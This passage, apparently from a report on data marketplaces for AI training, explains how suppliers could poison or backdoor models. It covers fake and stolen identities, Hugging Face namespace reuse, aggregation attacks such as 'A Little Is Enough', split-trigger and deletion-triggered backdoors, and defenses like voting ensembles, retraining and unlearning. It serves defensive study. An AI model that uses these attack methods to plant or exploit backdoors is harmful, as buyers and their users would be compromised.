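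The loss of about 5 percent is small because a player in the model gains only as much from cheating as from one honest exchange. A successful backdoor can be worth far more than one clean delivery, so the dues have to be much higher. A waiting period may cost a newcomer nothing. A newcomer that sells its first 18 deliveries at full price earns $3,600 while it waits. If it had to give them away at a production cost of $800 each, it would lose $14,400, more than it would gain from a $10,000 attack. But honest newcomers would lose the same amount, and their future business is worth only about $3,800 each, so none of them would join.

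Dues can also be a discount. New sellers on eBay had to accept lower prices, and when people traded cards for the game Magic, the person without a reputation had to send their card first. Friedman and Resnick found that transferring value from newcomers to established players wastes less than restricting newcomers to small transactions. By that reasoning, an operator should prefer discounts to the gradual access described earlier. But in a data marketplace, the main benefit of gradual access is that it limits how much poison a newcomer can deliver, and their model doesn't include that benefit.

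The simplest dues are an entry fee for every new name. Unlike a bond, a fee doesn't require anyone to decide who misbehaved. But the same fee is a greater burden for some people than for others. Friedman and Resnick give an example with $\alpha=0.1$ in which wealthy players value money one-hundredth as much as poor ones. A wealthy player who cheats gains 1 and has a 90 percent chance of needing a new name, so the fee has to be at least $1/(0.9\times 0.01)\approx 111$. A poor player's entire stay is worth only about 10, so this fee would keep poor players out. Similarly, a fee high enough to deter a criminal group would keep small clinics out of a medical-data marketplace.

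### Buying or stealing a record

An honest supplier that is leaving the market no longer needs its record. If it sells its account, the new owner starts with a score of 0.981 and the matching private key, so buyers' signature checks still succeed. Some platforms make transfers easy. According to site documentation cited in a Hugging Face forum thread, *Tools Availability For The Step 3.7 Flash Model*, a model repository keeps its download count when its owner renames or transfers it. This continuity helps the repository's users, but after a transfer it also gives the new owner's work credit for downloads the previous owner earned.

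Banning such sales also has a disadvantage. Friedman and Resnick cite research by the economist Tadelis in which people who can privately sell their name when they leave have a reason to behave well until then. In a data marketplace, being able to sell its name would give a supplier something to lose on its last delivery. But in another of Tadelis's models, names pass from more skilled players to less skilled ones, which makes a good name a weaker sign of quality.

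An operator could openly allow track records to be sold but make the new owner qualify again. A longer wait lowers the price a buyer will pay for the record, which gives the current owner less reason to protect it. When a single bad delivery can plant a backdoor, the operator should probably accept that weaker incentive and require the full waiting period.

Control can also pass to someone else without a sale. Users trusted XZ Utils because Lasse Collin had maintained it well for years, and Jia Tan inherited that trust along with the right to publish releases. In September 2025, attackers used a phishing email to steal the account of a developer who maintained chalk and debug, two of the most widely used packages on npm, and published malicious versions under his name. Halborn calls the equivalent theft from an AI agent a "score inheritance attack."

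Replacing keys regularly limits how long a stolen one is useful. The log has to link each new key to the old one, or honest suppliers would lose their records at every change. But a thief can use the same procedure to replace the supplier's key with their own. The operator can make this harder by requiring suppliers to sign each change with a second key that they keep offline. It can also notify the supplier and wait a few days before accepting the change. With Sigstore's short-lived certificates, a thief needs only the supplier's login to sign as the supplier.

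### Names that pass to a new owner

Someone can gain a good reputation by taking over a name that its previous owner has given up. Hugging Face identifies models by the author's name and the model's name. Saraf and Balassiano (2025) found in *Model Namespace Reuse* that when an author deletes their account, anyone can register the author's name again and upload a different model at the old address. Software that fetches the model by name will then download the replacement.

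If the author deletes the model, downloads fail and users may notice. The danger is greater when the author first transfers the model to another account, for instance after a merger. Hugging Face then redirects requests from the old address to the new one, so downloads keep working. If the old account later disappears and an attacker registers its name, the redirect stops and users start receiving the attacker's model without interruption.

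Saraf and Balassiano, of the security company Palo Alto Networks, tried this on two large cloud services. Google's Vertex AI and Microsoft's Azure AI Foundry both offered models whose authors' accounts no longer existed on Hugging Face, and Google marked its listings as verified for deployment. The researchers registered one vacant account name for each service and uploaded a model containing code that connected back to their own servers. When the services deployed these models, the researchers gained access to the environments running them. Google's was an isolated container with limited permissions. The researchers then removed the code. They also found thousands of open-source projects that referred to models under vacant names.

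After Saraf and Balassiano reported the problem in February 2025, Google began scanning daily for models without an author and blocking their deployment. In September 2025, they wrote that anyone who fetched models by name alone was still at risk. Buyers can protect themselves by specifying the exact version they want, since an attacker's replacement won't match it, or by keeping their own copy of a model they have checked.

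The lapsed web domains in image datasets, which Carlini and colleagues described in 2023, are an older example of the same weakness. Specifying a version protects people who download models the same way published hashes protect users of those datasets.

The safest policy for a marketplace is never to reissue a name, but people could then occupy good names forever. GitLab's *Name Squatting Policy* assigns names on the code-hosting site to whoever asks first and forbids reserving them. When someone requests a dormant name, its holder has to reply that they want to keep it, and just logging in isn't enough. This frees unused names, but a marketplace that followed the same policy would have to make sure that the new holder didn't inherit the old holder's record.

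### Tying one record to one party

Ford and Strauss (2008) argue that people are usually unaccountable online because they can discard their identities, not because they are anonymous. An operator therefore doesn't need to know who a supplier is, as long as each supplier can have only one identity. Ford and Strauss proposed "pseudonym parties," where people meet in person and each receives one virtual identity. Holding the parties at the same time would prevent anyone from attending two and collecting two identities.

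Friedman and Resnick suggest a method that works remotely. A trusted intermediary checks a person's real identity and then certifies one pseudonym for them without seeing it. They compare this to signing the outside of a sealed envelope lined with carbon paper, which copies the signature onto the letter inside. Digitally, the person multiplies their new public key by a random number before sending it, then removes that number from the signed result. The intermediary knows that the person has a pseudonym, but not which one. The intermediary can still guess from the timing if the person starts using the pseudonym immediately, so the person should wait for a random period first.

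Each pseudonym would be valid in one setting, such as a single marketplace or a whole industry. A broader setting makes bans more effective and gives buyers a longer record, but also lets outsiders connect activities that a supplier would rather keep separate.

Proof of personhood applies the same idea to people in general. World ID, for example, scans a person's irises and checks the resulting code against the codes of people already registered. This could suit a marketplace such as Verb, where individuals sell their own data. It suits companies much less, because a firm with 500 employees could obtain 500 identities, and an attacker could pay strangers to register on its behalf.

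Company registers have a similar gap because one owner can set up ten companies, so the operator would have to find out who controls each supplier. As with the hospital credentials, the protection depends on how thorough the issuer's checks are.

Every defense also imposes costs on honest suppliers.

| Defense | Cost in privacy | Cost in openness and exclusion |
|---|---|---|
| Legal identity and ownership checks | The operator learns who is behind each supplier | Excludes anonymous suppliers and people without the right papers |
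| Entry fee | Payment may reveal who the supplier is | Excludes suppliers with little money or few sales |
| Proof of personhood | May require a body scan | Excludes people who refuse or can't reach a scanner |
| Ratings only after a paid sale | Links each rating to a payment | Ignores experience from free samples and unpaid consortia |
| Key rotation | Little | A supplier that loses its keys may lose its record |
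| Non-transferable records | The operator must monitor who controls each account | An honest successor starts from nothing after a merger |
| Alerts when control changes | Buyers learn about sales and staff changes | Honest new owners may lose customers |

For most commercial marketplaces, ownership checks seem to be the best starting point, because they address both fake suppliers and whitewashing. A marketplace for whistleblowers or patients might reasonably choose certified pseudonyms instead. Alerts are easy to add when the operator can see the change, as with a new key, a renamed account or a new registered owner. But someone who buys the whole company that runs an account gets its licence, keys and staff, and may not tell the operator. Even a prompt alert comes too late for customers who have already trained a model on the new owner's first delivery.

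## Limiting and undoing the damage a trusted supplier can do

An operator that keeps 100 suppliers for long enough will probably admit one that attacks. It can limit in advance how much any one supplier can change a model, and prepare to repair the model afterward. Both require knowing who supplied which data, so the signed log is useful even when the reputation score has failed.

### Capping each supplier's share

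The simplest limit is a cap on the share of a training set that one supplier may provide. It works well against harm that depends on that share, such as general sabotage or the hidden bias of Phantom Transfer.

Caps do much less against backdoors, because planting one can take as few as 250 documents. A cap against backdoors therefore has to be a number of documents rather than a percentage, and that number is probably too small for most marketplaces. If our buyer limited each supplier to 100 documents, it would need 10,000 suppliers to collect a million, and three suppliers working together could still deliver 300, which could be enough for a backdoor. Fine-tuning would need an even lower cap.

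The cap should also cover everything one owner contributes, at every stage of training. Otherwise a seller could use two names to carry out Sanderson and colleagues' two-stage attack. Zhang and colleagues' benchmark of federated-learning attacks includes one split among several participants, who each train on one piece of a trigger. The complete trigger activates the backdoor in the finished model, even though no participant trained on all of it.

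In federated learning, participants can also lie about how much data they have. The standard averaging rule weights each update by the size of the participant's dataset, which the coordinator never sees. Suppose ten hospitals have 1,000 records each and one of them claims 91,000. Its weight rises from 10 percent to 91 percent (91,000/100,000). Capping every weight at 10 percent cancels the effect of the lie, but it would also underweight a hospital that really did have 91,000 records.

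### Robust aggregation as a cap on influence

Equal weights still don't limit the size of an update. The median and the trimmed mean, which drops the $k$ largest and $k$ smallest values before averaging, both solve this problem. In the earlier example, where nine honest participants send values near 1 and a tenth sends −59, the trimmed mean with $k=1$ stays between 0.9 and 1.1. But if two of the ten send −59, trimming removes only one of those values and the result is about −6.5. The operator has to set $k$ at least as high as the number of attackers, which is possible only if the attackers are a minority.

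Even a minority can exploit the ordinary disagreement among honest participants. Zhang and colleagues describe an attack called "A Little Is Enough," which calculates how far attackers can deviate without standing out. If $f$ of $n$ participants are dishonest and honest values follow a bell curve, the attackers can shift their value by $z$ standard deviations, where $z$ is the largest number that satisfies

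$$\Phi(z) < \frac{n-\lfloor n/2+1\rfloor}{n-f}$$

and $\Phi(z)$ is the share of a bell curve lying below $z$. With 12 attackers among 50 participants, the right-hand side is 24/38 and $z$ is about 0.34. All 12 attackers send a value 0.34 standard deviations below the honest average. About 14 of the 38 honest values will be lower still, so the attackers occupy places 15 to 26 in the ranking, and the median of 50 values lands exactly on theirs. More than a third of the honest participants look more extreme than the attackers do.

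Other attacks in the benchmark exploit gaps in robust rules. Many rules guarantee that the result stays within a set distance of the honest average, but not that it points the same way. Late in training the honest average is small, so a result only a short distance from it can move the model backward. In the mimic attack, dishonest participants copy one honest participant, whose data then count several times over. No filter can identify the copies by their content, because that content is honest.

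All of these rules need an honest majority, which a credential check can help secure. They also treat a supplier with 50 useful deliveries the same as a newcomer.

### The influence limiter

A supplier's influence could instead depend on how much good the supplier has done so far. *Manipulation-Resistant Recommender Systems through Influence Limits* describes a method of this kind, which Resnick and Sami first published in 2007. They designed it for websites that use other people's ratings to predict which films or articles a user will like. Sellers may create fake raters on these sites to promote their products. The method doesn't assume that most raters are honest.

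The system starts with a prediction of how much a target user will like an item and adjusts it as each rater's opinion arrives. When the target user finally rates the item, the system can calculate whether each adjustment made the prediction better or worse. A rater gains credit for reducing the error and loses credit for increasing it. In simplified form,

$$R_{t+1}=R_t+w_t\,g_t,\qquad w_t=\min(1,R_t),$$

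where $R_t$ is the rater's credit, $w_t$ is the weight its next rating receives, and $g_t$ is the reduction in error that the rating would bring at full weight. It ranges from −1, the worst possible harm, to 1.

Since a rater's weight never exceeds its credit, the rater can never lose more credit than it has. The total harm it causes is therefore at most the total good it has done plus its starting credit. Resnick and Sami set the starting credit at $c/n$, which gives their theorem that an attacker with up to $n$ fake identities can't cause more than $c$ in total net damage across all items. A rater who wants the most influence also does best by rating honestly.

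Suppose an operator wants to limit the total damage from 100 fake identities to 1, so each rater starts with a credit of 0.01. If each of a good rater's opinions would reduce the error by 0.25 at full weight, its credit grows by 25 percent per rating. It reaches full weight after 21 ratings, with a credit of about 1.08. If it then does the maximum harm of 1, its credit falls to 0.08, and it has still done slightly more good than harm.

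In the meantime, the system ignored good advice. At full weight those 21 ratings would have reduced the error by 5.25, but under the limiter they reduced it by only 1.07. Protecting against 10,000 fake identities instead of 100 requires a starting credit of 0.0001 and a wait of 42 ratings, only twice as long. Resnick and Sami proved that the information lost per honest rater grows at most in proportion to $\log(n/c)$, and that no method with the same guarantee can do fundamentally better, because an informed rater and a lucky guesser look alike until they have rated many items. If an attacker can create unlimited identities, a robust system has to ignore everyone. An identity check that keeps $n$ small therefore lets an operator listen to honest suppliers sooner.

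The method would transfer fairly well to sloppy or useless data. An operator could turn measurements like Gauntlet's into credit. The limiter would then give newcomers access gradually. For example, a new supplier with a credit of 0.01 might get only 100 of its 10,000 documents into the training set.

Resnick and Sami's limit on damage doesn't transfer to backdoors. A recommender system eventually learns the target user's real opinion, so a rater loses credit for harmful ratings, but a buyer may never discover a backdoor. If a delivery is valued by how many good documents it contains, our supplier's poisoned 51st delivery earns about 97.5 percent of the usual credit. The theorem still holds, but it limits only measured error, which doesn't include the harm a backdoor does. Resnick and Sami also count only the immediate effect of each rating, not how it misleads later predictions. Such delayed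 effects are common in training on mixed data. Clarke and colleagues, for example, found that clean documents activated poison that had been harmless alone.

*Provably Manipulation-Resistant Reputation Systems* (Christiano, 2014) describes a later protocol for users who repeatedly decide whether to deal with one another. Each honest user's worst-case total loss grows more slowly than the number of dealings and doesn't depend on the number of users. The guarantee also holds simultaneously for several groups with incompatible tastes, which would suit a marketplace whose buyers want different things. But because it only limits total loss over many dealings, it gives little protection to a buyer whom a single delivery could ruin.

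### What a buyer gains by knowing the sources

Knowing who sent each record makes some kinds of corruption far less damaging. Suppose a buyer wants to estimate how often something occurs, and 1 percent of its million records are corrupt. If the bad records could be anywhere in the data, they can shift the estimate by about 0.01, and collecting more data with the same share of corruption won't reduce that error. If they all come from one of 100 known suppliers, each providing 10,000 records, the buyer can compare the suppliers' averages. Honest suppliers' averages differ by chance by about $1/\sqrt{10{,}000}=0.01$, so a dishonest supplier whose average differs by much more stands out. One that stays within that range shifts the total by only about 0.0001, because it provides just 1 percent of the records.

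Qiao and Valiant proved in 2018 that this reasoning holds for estimating a whole distribution. If a small share $\varepsilon$ of suppliers is dishonest and each supplier sends $k$ records, the unavoidable error is proportional to $\varepsilon/\sqrt{k}$, plus any real differences among the honest suppliers. Konstantinov and colleagues found a similar result for classifiers in 2020. If an attacker can corrupt a fixed share of a single pool, they can prevent every algorithm from approaching the best possible accuracy, however large the pool. But an algorithm can still approach it when the attacker can corrupt only a minority of sources, even completely, provided that the honest sources have similar data and each supplies enough of it.

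This advantage shrinks as models grow. *The poison of dimensionality* (2024) analyzes linear and logistic models trained with robust aggregation. Ignoring constants, poisoners can take full control of a model trained on pooled data once it has more than about $(H/P)^2$ parameters, where $H$ and $P$ are the numbers of honest and poisoned records. Keeping each source's data separate raises the limit to roughly $N(H/P)^2$, where $N$ is the number of records per source and $H$ and $P$ now count sources. With one dishonest supplier among 100, each supplying 10,000 records, the limit rises from about 9,800 parameters to 98 million. Language models have billions of parameters, which exceeds even the higher limit, but they aren't linear, so these figures are only a rough guide.

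The results of Qiao and Valiant and of Konstantinov and colleagues limit average error. A backdoor with a rare trigger adds almost nothing to that average, so ruling one out requires a guarantee for each individual answer.

### One vote per supplier

Levine and Feizi (2020), in *Deep Partition Aggregation*, found a way to give such a guarantee without detecting any poison. They split the training set into parts, train a separate submodel on each part and let the submodels vote. Adding or removing one training example changes only one part, and so at most one vote. If 50 submodels vote 32 to 18 for an answer, an attacker who controls six of the majority's votes can only bring the result to 26 to 24. A seventh could force a tie. In general, the answer withstands $k$ corrupted submodels if

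$$V_1-V_2\ge 2k+1,$$

where $V_1$ and $V_2$ are the votes for the two most popular answers.

*On Practical Aspects of Aggregation Defenses against Data Poisoning Attacks* (2023) notes that the guarantee also covers backdoors, as long as the trigger can't fool a model trained on clean data. The buyer doesn't need to know the trigger, because the submodels vote on the actual input, including any trigger in it. An AI agent could refuse to carry out a command unless the vote was won by a large enough margin.

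The guarantee depends on how the buyer divides the data. Levine and Feizi assign each example to a part by a calculation on its content, which scatters a supplier's documents more or less at random. Our supplier's 250 poisoned documents would then reach all or nearly all of the 50 submodels, making the guarantee worthless. If the buyer keeps each supplier's documents together, with two suppliers to a part, all 250 end up in one submodel and the supplier controls one vote. A supplier with ten accounts in ten different parts would control ten votes, so this protection again depends on knowing who owns each account. The buyer could also limit newcomers' combined votes by putting them all into the same few parts.

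*Contributor-Aware Defenses Against Adversarial Backdoor Attacks* (2022) trains one submodel per contributor in this way. Because each contributor supplies little data, each submodel also learns from everyone else's examples with the labels removed. This is reasonable if attackers can tamper only with labels, and a trustworthy pool of unlabeled data helps considerably. On a standard set of 50,000 training images, Levine and Feizi could guarantee at least half of the test answers against nine inserted or deleted images. When attackers could change only the labels, the same guarantee held against more than 300 false labels. A market for ratings could therefore get much stronger protection than a market for documents.

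Voting on text is harder than voting on labels. Each word depends on the words before it, so one changed word can alter the rest of the answer. *Towards Poisoning Robustness Certification for Natural Language Generation* (Ghitu and Wicker, 2026) distinguishes a strict guarantee that the attacker can't change any word from a looser one that the attacker can't produce a particular harmful output, though it may change the wording in harmless ways.

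They tested the looser guarantee on a model that chooses which software tool to use. They divided 50,000 examples into 500 parts of 100 and fine-tuned a separate copy of a 1-billion-parameter model on each part. In one version they adjusted all the layers, and in another they adjusted only the last three, which takes less compute.

| Setup | Correct tool chosen | Changed examples needed to alter the median answer | Time per answer on one GPU |
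|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 40% | no guarantee | 0.3 seconds |
| 500 submodels, all layers | 67% | 249 | 150 seconds |
| 500 submodels, last three layers | 54% | 163 | about 25 seconds |

249 is close to the maximum possible with 500 votes. Guarantees for longer text were weaker. With 20 submodels trained on preference data, standard voting guaranteed an average of only about six tokens against an attacker who changes one example, and half a token against one who changes nine. The looser guarantee, for a specific harmful reply, still covered about nine tokens in the same model against an attacker who changes nine examples.

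Voting also helped against a real attack far beyond what the theorem covers. Ghitu and Wicker poisoned 10 percent of the preference data to make models mention a chosen name, such as Tesla. In the worst case for a single model, the attack worked 48.9 percent of the time, compared with 5.7 percent when 20 submodels voted.

Training the submodels takes little more computation than training one model, since each sees only a small part of the data. Using them takes much more, because all 500 must run for every answer. Running them at the same time on many processors would bring the wait back to 0.3 seconds but wouldn't reduce the total computation. For pretraining, the lack of data is an even bigger obstacle. By the rule of 20 tokens per parameter, a fiftieth of the text for a 13-billion-parameter model suits a model with only 260 million parameters, and 50 such models voting together wouldn't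 match the large one. Voting is more realistic for fine-tuning, but then all the submodels start from the same pretrained model, and a backdoor in that model would make them all vote for the same wrong answer.

There may be no general method much better than voting. *Lethal Dose Conjecture on Data Poisoning* (2022) proposes that if a task takes $n$ clean examples to learn, a dataset of $N$ examples can tolerate only on the order of $N/n$ poisoned ones, and that voting comes within a constant factor of that limit. For a task that takes 10,000 documents to learn, our buyer's million documents could tolerate around 100 poisoned ones. But the conjecture concerns poison that could be anywhere in the dataset, so a buyer who knows which source each document came from can do better by keeping each source's data separate.

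The voting guarantee is also pessimistic because it assumes that one bad example gives the attacker complete control of a submodel. *Exact Certification of Neural Networks and Partition Aggregation Ensembles against Label Poisoning* (2026) instead uses information from inside the submodels to calculate how well they withstand false labels.

### When past updates help and when they mislead

Robust aggregation usually evaluates each round of updates separately, and "A Little Is Enough" exploits this. Its attackers look ordinary in every round but always deviate in the same direction, while honest participants' random deviations tend to cancel out. After 100 rounds, an honest participant's average deviation has shrunk to about 0.1 standard deviations while an attacker's is still 0.34, so a coordinator that keeps a record of past updates can tell them apart.

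Karimireddy, He and Jaggi showed in *Learning from History for Byzantine Robust Optimization* (2021) that rules with no memory can't reliably defeat attacks spread over time. In their method, each participant sends a running average of its updates,

$$m_t=\beta\,m_{t-1}+(1-\beta)\,g_t,$$

where $g_t$ is the new update and $\beta$ sets the length of the memory. The coordinator then shrinks any average that lies too far from the previous combined result. With $\beta=0.9$, random noise in the averages falls to about 23 percent of its original level. An attacker who could hide a shift of 0.34 standard deviations can now hide only about 0.08.

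The method relies on each participant staying honest or dishonest throughout. Suppose an attacker steals accounts in rotation and controls a different ten of the 50 participants in each round. At least 80 percent of participants are honest at any moment, but after five rounds every running average contains poison. Averaging over past rounds helps expose a persistent attacker, but here it carries the damage into later rounds. With $\beta=0.9$, a poisoned update keeps 59 percent of its original effect on the average five rounds later.

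*Dynamic Byzantine-Robust Learning* (Dorfman, Yehya and Levy, 2024) addresses this problem by having participants compute their updates from much more data in randomly chosen rounds. This reduces the noise without carrying anything over from earlier rounds. Training is nearly as fast as with a fixed set of attackers if the set changes at most around 100 times in 10,000 rounds. In general, the limit is about the square root of the number of rounds.

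*EnCAgg*, by Zhang and colleagues, also does not rely on a long history. It uses the distance between the updates of two participants known to be honest to estimate how far apart honest updates normally are. It compares updates only along the two directions in which they differ most, so an attacker whose updates differ mainly in other directions might go undetected.

An operator's choice between long and short memory depends on who the participants are. In a consortium of ten drug companies, the more likely threat is a participant that drifts steadily off course, and a long memory helps. A long memory can do harm in an open network where people trade or steal accounts. It also works against an honest hospital whose updates always differ from the others in the same direction because its patients are unusual.

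### Tracing the harm and warning buyers

Suppose a bank customer accidentally types the trigger and the assistant reveals someone's account details. The bank now knows that its model is compromised, but not which of its 100 suppliers is responsible. If it trained submodels on data split by supplier, it can check which submodels voted for the harmful answer. Otherwise it has to trace the answer back to the training data.

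Influence functions, one tool for this, estimate how much each training example contributed to a particular output, but the estimates are often too noisy to single out the poison. *Using Influence Functions to Unlearn Poisons* improves on them by altering the affected input in various ways and recalculating. The alterations consistently and sharply reduce the estimated influence of poisoned examples but have no such consistent effect on clean ones. The method worked against three kinds of attack on image models, but it can be used only after someone has seen the model misbehave at least once.

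Once the bank has found some of the poisoned documents, the log links their hashes to the delivery and the supplier. The operator should then quarantine everything from that supplier, including deliveries still waiting for a check, and suspend any other accounts with the same owner. It also needs to search the 50 "clean" deliveries for the trigger, since the supplier may have attacked earlier without anyone noticing.

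Removing a dataset from the marketplace doesn't affect the copies that buyers already have. The operator has to contact everyone who bought from the supplier, and those buyers have to warn anyone who built on their models. The warning should include the hashes of the affected files, so that buyers can search their bills of materials. Buyers also need the backdoor's trigger to test their models, but anyone else who learns the trigger can use the backdoor. The operator should probably give it to affected buyers privately and publish it only after they have had time to act.

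### Retraining without the supplier

The surest repair is to retrain the model without the poisoned data, but this works only if the buyer removes nearly all of it. Goel, Prabhu and colleagues tested this on image classifiers in *Corrective Machine Unlearning* (2024). They manipulated 1 percent of the training data, in one case by adding a small white patch and a false label. Even after they removed 80 percent of the manipulated images and retrained from scratch, the remaining 20 percent still caused harm.

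If an investigator finds 200 of the 250 poisoned documents in our supplier's delivery, the other 50 might therefore still be enough to corrupt the model, especially during fine-tuning. The buyer can remove them without identifying them, because it knows which 10,000 documents came from this supplier and can delete them all, losing 1 percent of its data. A buyer who collected the same million documents from the open web couldn't do this. Being able to delete everything from one supplier is perhaps the clearest benefit of verifiable records, and it doesn't depend on whether the supplier's reputation was a reliable guide.

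Retraining a large model can cost as much as training it the first time. A buyer with 50 submodels has to retrain only the one that used the supplier's data. A buyer who saved intermediate versions during training can restart from the last one that predates the supplier's data, but this saves nothing if the buyer shuffled all the data together at the start, as is usual.

In federated learning, retraining also requires the participants to do their share of the work again. *FedRecover* (Cao, Jia and colleagues, 2022) avoids most of that work. During the original training, the coordinator saves every model and every participant's update. When it later discovers the attackers, it starts over without them, and in most rounds it uses the remaining participants' saved updates to estimate what they would send now. The estimates gradually drift, so the coordinator asks for real updates in the first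 and last rounds, at regular intervals, and whenever an estimate looks implausibly large.

In one test, 40 attackers had planted a backdoor in a model that recognizes handwritten digits, and the backdoor worked every time. Full retraining and FedRecover both cut its success rate to 1 percent and left the model with a 7 percent error rate on ordinary digits, but FedRecover saved participants 88 percent of the work on average. It also still worked when the coordinator had misidentified some participants. Storing the updates is a drawback for larger models. With ten participants and 1.2 billion parameters at four bytes each, they take up 48 gigabytes per round, or 48 terabytes for 1,000 rounds. The coordinator must also see each participant's individual updates, which some consortia use encryption to prevent.

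### Whether unlearning removes the poison

Unlearning methods try to adjust a trained model so that it behaves as if it had never seen certain data, using a fraction of the computing that retraining would take. In *Machine Unlearning Fails to Remove Data Poisoning Attacks*, Pawelczyk, Di and colleagues (2024) tested eight of these methods on an image classifier and on GPT-2, a small early language model. The conditions were generous, since each method was given every poisoned example and up to 10 percent of the computing used for the original training. No method removed every kind of poison, and none consistently matched retraining.

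The results depended on the attacker's goal. When 1,250 of 50,000 images were poisoned to lower a classifier's overall accuracy, that accuracy was 69.6 percent. Continuing to train on the clean images raised it to 86.7 percent, close to the 89.2 percent from full retraining. The same method usually failed against attacks on specific inputs, even while overall accuracy looked fine. Some other methods did great harm, including gradient ascent, which reverses the training steps for the poisoned examples and reduced this classifier's accuracy to that of random guessing.

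Pawelczyk and colleagues offer two explanations, which they checked on simpler models. Poison moves a model further than the same amount of ordinary data does, so undoing it takes more work. Poison also moves the model in directions that training on clean data hardly affects. *Position* (2026) draws on these results to argue that poison is a good general test of unlearning, because it shows whether a behavior is gone, not only whether the model avoids repeating certain text.

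Later work is more encouraging, although the buyer must first detect the poisoned examples. *Detect, Unlearn, Restore* (2026) applies gradient ascent to models that summarize text, using very small steps and regular checks that stop the process if quality falls below 95 percent of its original level. Unlearning about 1,000 detected examples took 30 to 40 minutes on one GPU and hardly affected ordinary summaries.

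In *Subtract the Corruption*, Mozafari, Wani and colleagues (2025) repair a corrupted model without its original training data, which would help the buyer of a finished model. They make a small set of examples with the same kind of corruption, briefly train the model on them, measure how its weights change, and subtract a multiple of that change. This nearly eliminated backdoors with little loss of accuracy, but the buyer has to know the trigger well enough to make the examples.

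A buyer may be able to remove some backdoors without knowing their triggers. In *Backdoor Unlearning Generalization*, Bouger, Lasnier and colleagues (2026) studied six language models of up to 8 billion parameters, each with several backdoors, such as switching to French or writing in capitals. They removed one backdoor at a time by training the model on examples in which normal text followed the trigger. In an 8-billion-parameter Llama model, removing the German backdoor or the backdoors that changed capitalization also suppressed the French one. Training for just as long on about 84 million tokens of clean text had no effect on any backdoor. They suggest that developers could plant their own backdoors and then remove them, in the hope of removing an attacker's too.

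Backdoors that produced a fixed sentence, such as "MY NAME IS BOB," mostly survived when other kinds of backdoor were removed. That is a bad sign for the bank and for anyone running an AI agent, because an attacker who wants an agent to issue one particular command also wants a fixed output. Removing one backdoor also worked against another when the two removals changed the model's internal activity in similar ways, but a buyer can't check this for a backdoor it hasn't found.

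Deleting data can even be part of an attack. *When Forgetting Triggers Backdoors* (Arazzi, Nocera and Vinod P., 2025) describes an attacker who spreads a weak malicious signal through the training data, then requests the removal of selected clean examples, which strengthens the signal into a working backdoor. A supplier could carry out the second step by withdrawing some of its own harmless documents, perhaps citing privacy law. An operator should therefore retest a model after deleting data at a supplier's request, as it would after adding data.
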